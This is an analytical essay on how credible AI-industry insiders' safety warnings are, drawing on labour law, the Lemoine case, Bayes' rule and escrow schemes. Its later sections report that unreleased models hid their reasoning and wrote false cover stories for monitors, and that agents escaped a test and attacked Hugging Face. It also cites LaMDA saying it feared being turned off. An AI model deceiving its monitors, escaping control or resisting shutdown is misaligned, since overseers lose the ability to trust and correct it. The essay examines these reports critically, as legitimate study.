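Employees who act together have some legal protection even if no whistleblower law covers them. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects workers' "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. OpenAI has no recognised union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the act to seven non-union workers in Baltimore who were fired after walking out of a freezing machine shop. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, can order an employer to reinstate such workers and pay their lost wages.

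The act mainly protects workers who complain about their own conditions, which seriously limits its use to people worried about others. In 2004 the board declined to protect two nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were complaining on behalf of the residents. AI staff who wrote only about the danger to the public might lose for the same reason. They would have a stronger case if they also objected to their own working conditions, such as very long hours before a launch, retaliation against colleagues or contracts that forbid them to talk.

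The act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors. Hubinger leads a team, so it would probably not protect him, and it would not protect a freelance tester. An employee can also lose protection by publicly attacking her employer's product without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute. The act would have been of little use to Coxon, who wrote his post alone and was leaving anyway. It would most help a group of ordinary employees who jointly demanded a better whistleblowing policy.

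### When the staff backed the chief executive

The most powerful collective action by AI workers so far was in support of a chief executive. In November 2023, 738 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Sam Altman and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to remove Altman. OpenAI rehired Altman shortly afterward.

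The OpenAI employees had several advantages that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories lacked. They made a specific demand, nearly all of the staff joined in, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. OpenAI would have been worth very little without them, and some investors were already considering legal action against the board. The signatories in July 2026 made up perhaps a tenth of the industry's staff and did not threaten to leave.

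The 2023 letter also shows that collective pressure can weaken oversight. The directors had information about Altman's candour that most employees lacked, and did not share it. Staff who saw their company and the value of their shares collapsing for no stated reason had good grounds to side with the person they knew. A better explanation from the board might have divided them, or it might have made no difference, because the shares were at risk either way.

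### Which conditions made a difference?

In none of the cases in the table did a developer visibly change course while a warning remained private. The table can contain only cases that became public, so this doesn't show that publicity is essential. If a manager quietly repeats a test because someone complained, the press doesn't report it. Stubben and Welch's two million reports give some idea of how much of this outsiders miss. The cases better support the narrower conclusion that dissenters need publicity once their managers have refused them.

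The table can't show how much expertise and access matter, because almost everyone in it had both. Other evidence suggests that both matter. Dyck and colleagues found that access made people more likely to expose fraud, and METR and Redwood could not have corrected OpenAI's account of the attack without its logs.

A specific warning seems to lead to a specific response. Former employees showed journalists a clause in a contract, and OpenAI removed the clause. But when Coxon warned that the industry was moving too fast, executives could agree without admitting to any particular failure, and Anthropic then decided for itself how much slowing down was enough. The disruption a remedy would cause also matters. Removing the clause delayed no models, whereas the two employees who asked for better monitoring had executives who thought it would disrupt the release schedule. OpenAI improved its monitoring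 only after the attack had made the consequences of poor monitoring obvious.

None of this proves that a particular warning caused a particular change. The developer may have planned the change already and announced it when people were paying attention, or the same event may have alarmed both the dissenter and her employer. Dated documents would help show what happened. An August draft of Amodei's essay would reduce Coxon's share of the credit, and an email from 9 September asking for a response to Coxon's post would increase it.

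The case of OpenAI's exit contracts comes closest to a proper test because it includes a period without publicity. By its own account, OpenAI had noticed the clause about a month before Vox published it, but the company did not write to reassure former employees until six days after the article appeared.

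## How much should an insider's warning be believed?

A warning can be wrong even if it changes a company's plans. An insider may have seen only part of the evidence, as Allan McDonald had in the Challenger inquiry.

Many people choose safety work because they already think AI is dangerous, and they may read an ambiguous result as confirmation. Colleagues whose bonuses depend on a launch may make the opposite mistake. Someone the company has dismissed or passed over for promotion also has a motive to exaggerate. But a grievance is poor evidence that a claim is false, because people punished for accurate warnings also have grievances.

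Anonymous claims are the hardest to assess. A good reporter knows who her sources are and how they learned what they told her, but her readers usually don't. They may not be able to tell whether two articles quote the same person.

### The engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient

Blake Lemoine had access to the system he was worried about and attracted worldwide attention, but his evidence persuaded almost no other expert. A senior software engineer on Google's Responsible AI team, he spent months testing the company's chatbot, LaMDA, and in 2022 claimed that it was sentient, or able to feel. He gave Google transcripts of nine conversations and a written argument, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*. In one conversation, LaMDA's replies included statements that it was a person and feared being turned off.

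Lemoine's internal report was more careful than the headlines about whether LaMDA was sentient. He wrote that "we can't answer that question definitively at this point", according to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*.

Google told The Washington Post that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns, and that there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)". It put him on paid leave for leaking confidential information and for other conduct, including trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports Lemoine's reply that he had only made the introduction and that LaMDA had hired the lawyer. Google later dismissed him. It said LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews (Fortune, 2022).

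*A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reports that AI researchers who agreed on little else agreed that Lemoine was wrong. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the claim "nonsense on stilts". He pointed out that LaMDA had learned to predict text from human dialogue. Such a system will write convincingly about its feelings whether or not it has any, so Lemoine's transcripts could not show whether LaMDA had feelings. The transcripts had also been edited for "readability and narrative coherence", according to a note on the document quoted in Mind Matters' *When LaMDA "Talked" to a Google Engineer, Turns Out It Had Help* (2022).

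More access would not have helped Lemoine much, because researchers had not agreed on a test whose result would differ depending on whether LaMDA was sentient. His critics had no such test either, so they relied on their understanding of how language models work.

Kahn suggests that Lemoine's story spread partly because Google had already forced out Timnit Gebru and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. Google's treatment of earlier critics was a reason to listen to Lemoine, but it had no bearing on whether LaMDA could feel. Lemoine also complained that the training data for such models left out many of the world's cultures. Other researchers could check that claim by examining the data, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss everything he said because he was probably wrong about sentience.

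### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For a warning about a model, it says:

P(dangerous | warning) = P(warning | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(warning)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule needs three numbers: how common dangerous releases are, how often staff warn about them, and how often they warn about safe ones. Nobody has measured these for AI, so the figures here are only illustrative.

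Suppose 10% of releases are dangerous, and staff warn about 50% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 releases, staff warn about 50 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Of these 140 warnings, 50 are correct, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 36%. Most warnings are false alarms even though staff are five times as likely to warn about a dangerous release as a safe one. If nobody warns, the probability of danger falls to 5.8%.

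Now suppose employees fear retaliation, so they warn about only 20% of dangerous releases and 2% of safe ones. A warning now raises the probability of danger to about 53%, because few people speak up without a strong reason. But silence is less reassuring because it still leaves an 8.3% chance of danger, and 80 of the 100 dangerous releases now go ahead without a warning, up from 50.

These results assume that fear mostly suppresses weak warnings. In the example, fear removes 80% of false alarms but only 60% of correct warnings. The table shows what happens if that assumption is wrong.

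| Effect of fear | Staff warn if dangerous | Staff warn if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear | 50% | 10% | 36% | 5.8% |
| Mostly suppresses weak warnings | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8.3% |
| Suppresses all warnings equally | 20% | 4% | 36% | 8.5% |
| Mostly suppresses strong warnings | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |

If fear suppresses all warnings equally, there are fewer of them, but each is as credible as before. If it mostly suppresses strong warnings, the ones that remain are also less credible. This could easily happen at an AI developer, because the people with the best evidence are often the easiest to identify, while someone with only a general worry could be any of thousands of employees. So a warning isn't necessarily serious just because the person took a risk to give it.

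A warning is also weak evidence if the person would probably have given it even if the release were safe. If an employee warns about 90% of dangerous releases and 80% of safe ones, a warning raises the probability that a release is dangerous only from 10% to 11%. A company's assurances can be weak evidence for the same reason. If a developer calls its model safe in 99% of safe releases and 95% of dangerous ones, its assurance lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.6%.

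The starting probability matters just as much. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A warning five times as likely before a disaster as before a safe flight should raise the engineers' estimate to about 1 in 21, but the managers' only to about 1 in 20,000. The two groups could hear the same warning, reason correctly from it and still disagree about whether to launch.

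A warning can justify a precaution even if it is probably wrong. Suppose another week of tests would cost a developer $20 million and would reliably catch any real danger. With a 36% chance that the danger is real, the tests are worth the money if they would then prevent more than about $56 million of harm.

### Reports that nobody can verify

A regulator may be unable to verify an employee's report, and acting on it may expose her. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a three-player game. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to stop misconduct by an agent, such as a manager. A monitor, such as an employee, can report the misconduct to the principal, but the agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against her if the principal intervenes.

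If the regulator inspects only after a report, the manager can infer from any inspection that an insider has talked. He can therefore threaten to retaliate against the insider if an inspection occurs, and she may keep quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal, such as a regulator, who responds too readily to information stops people from providing it.

A regulator can weaken a manager's threat to retaliate by inspecting after only some reports and sometimes inspecting without one. Suppose the manager threatens to punish an employee in a way that would cost her $1 million if an inspector arrives. If the regulator inspects after every report and never otherwise, reporting costs her $1 million. Suppose instead that it inspects after 60% of reports and in 20% of cases where nobody reports. Her expected loss is $600,000 if she reports and $200,000 if she doesn't, so reporting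 costs her only $400,000. The manager also learns less from an inspection. If he had thought there was a 10% chance that she would report him, an inspection raises the probability that she did to 25% instead of 100%.

The disadvantage is that the regulator ignores 40% of reports. It could act on every report and still keep the cost to her at $400,000, but it would then have to inspect 60% of the cases that nobody reported.

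Outside evaluators could give employees this kind of cover. If they requested the raw records of tests chosen partly at random every month, a manager whose test was chosen could not be sure that someone had complained about it. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research have nearly the opposite effect, because Apollo cannot talk freely to employees OpenAI has not approved. Random requests would not protect an employee whose complaint is so specific that the evaluator's questions identify her.

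The model is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting a quiet hotline. A company may receive no reports because it has no problems, or because its managers' threats have deterred employees from reporting them.

### Waiting for a second report

Being the first to complain is risky because others might not follow. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose that a trusted intermediary hold each complaint and forward it only when a set number of other people have complained about the same person. Someone who deposits a complaint may be the first to do so, but she knows it won't be forwarded alone.

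This arrangement could also make the complaints more credible. When people complain publicly, investigators must consider whether later accusers copied the first. People who deposit complaints separately can't have read one another's, so if the details match, the complaints probably describe something real. In the example with little fear, one warning raises the probability of danger to 36%. A second, independent warning raises it to about 74%, but a copy of the first leaves it at 36%.

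Ayres and Unkovic were mainly concerned with sexual harassment at universities. They simulated the effect of an escrow using values based on informal guesses by professors and students. If 10% of victims would complain directly, the escrow raises the chance that a harasser faces an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. But nearly 75% of deposited complaints go unmatched. If the escrow requires three complaints instead of two, 97% go unmatched and investigations become slightly less likely than with no escrow. An escrow also does slight harm where 70% of victims would complain directly, because some of them deposit a complaint instead and nobody acts on it.

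They therefore recommend escrows where most people keep quiet and more than one person probably knows about the wrongdoing. Depositors should remain free to complain directly at any time. They also suggest "informant escrows" that would release information to a newspaper, giving a reporter several sources from the start. Psst, the non-profit that matches technology workers with similar concerns, already does something close to this.

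An AI escrow would need a better way to match complaints than a harassment escrow does. A harassment complaint names a person, but two testers worried about the same model may describe different tests or use different words. A match might also come only after the model has been released. The intermediary could ask each depositor to set a deadline, after which it would offer to help her report alone. For a danger that could kill many people, requiring even two complaints may be too strict.

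Two colleagues can still agree to deposit the same false story with an intermediary, or they may honestly report an opinion they formed together. The intermediary would have to ask how each person knew what they reported.

### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published the broadest set of anonymous warnings so far, drawn from more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

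The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Multiple employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, said whether models had hidden their reasoning. We can infer little from this, since a company may have good reason not to discuss unreleased products.

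Anthropic's first point is a good answer to people who want the companies to keep their best models to themselves. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased at the time.

The table separates the statements that someone could check now from the predictions.

| Statement | Type | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | Checkable | Results from the same tests on both |
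| Models were hard to control in internal tests | Checkable | Test logs, and a definition of "control" |
| Some models hid their reasoning or wrote cover stories | Checkable | Raw chains of thought beside records of what the models did |
| Many employees think the models are too dangerous to release | Checkable | An anonymous survey of staff |
| Executives will put profit before safety | Prediction | Their later decisions |
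| Models smarter than people will succeed in tricking them | Prediction | Experiments on current models, but only in part |
| Researchers will or won't find a way to control the models | Prediction | Later research |

The statement about the models' power has the most public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

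The statements about control are also plausible, since they fit what OpenAI had already disclosed about Astra's chain of thought and the agents that escaped from a test. But the claim about cover stories goes further than those disclosures. METR and Redwood's investigators found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Newer models may behave worse, or the sources may have been describing a few striking examples. It also matters whether the testers had told the models to avoid detection, as OpenAI did in some of its tests of Astra.

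Two dozen sources is a small number when OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees in 2025. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the number is weak evidence of how common the worry is. If the sources had reached their views independently and were each as reliable as the staff in the example with little fear, their agreement would make the danger practically certain. But like the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, they had probably influenced one another. Agreement between people at two competing companies is better evidence, provided each group saw the behaviour in its own models.

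Marcus, who had ridiculed Lemoine's claim, took these warnings more seriously. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), he allowed that some of this might be public relations but thought some of it reflected "genuine fear". He has criticised language models for years, so his support is less surprising than it would be from an enthusiast. Genuine fear also doesn't make a belief true, and Lemoine seems to have been sincere too. But the claims about tests, unlike Lemoine's, concern behaviour that other people can look for in the logs.

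Marcus wants independent scientific panels to review models before release. He also says companies should never release a model without internal consensus that it is safe. The panels would directly address the problem of unverifiable claims. Requiring consensus would give a single mistaken employee a veto and tempt companies to hire only people who agree with them.

The charge that executives would choose profit is the hardest to assess. The Axios report includes no response from executives to this charge, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and six days after the article Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. These are modest evidence against the charge, but OpenAI's executives had reportedly put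 the release schedule ahead of better monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

The accounts of the tests are probably broadly right, though the article does not show how often the behaviour occurred or how severe it was. The view that nobody could ever release these models safely is much less certain, because the sources disagreed about whether the problems could be fixed.

Confidence in the warnings should rise if:

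- people on separate teams independently describe the same behaviour
- a reporter or evaluator sees dated logs that match their accounts
- sources repeat their claims under oath, as Greg Casar's call for the public to "hear directly from these employees" might allow
- employees who had previously thought the risks were small change their minds after seeing the tests
- a later system card reports similar results

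It should fall if:

- most of the sources turn out to have relied on the same memo or the same few colleagues
- the models hid their reasoning only when testers told them to
- an anonymous survey finds that few of the staff who work with the models share the concern
- evaluators with full access to the models and logs look for the behaviour and don't find it

Both companies had already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, so those evaluators may be able to look at the logs. If they find nothing, they should report which models and records they saw, because a search that missed the relevant tests would be little reason to disbelieve the employees.
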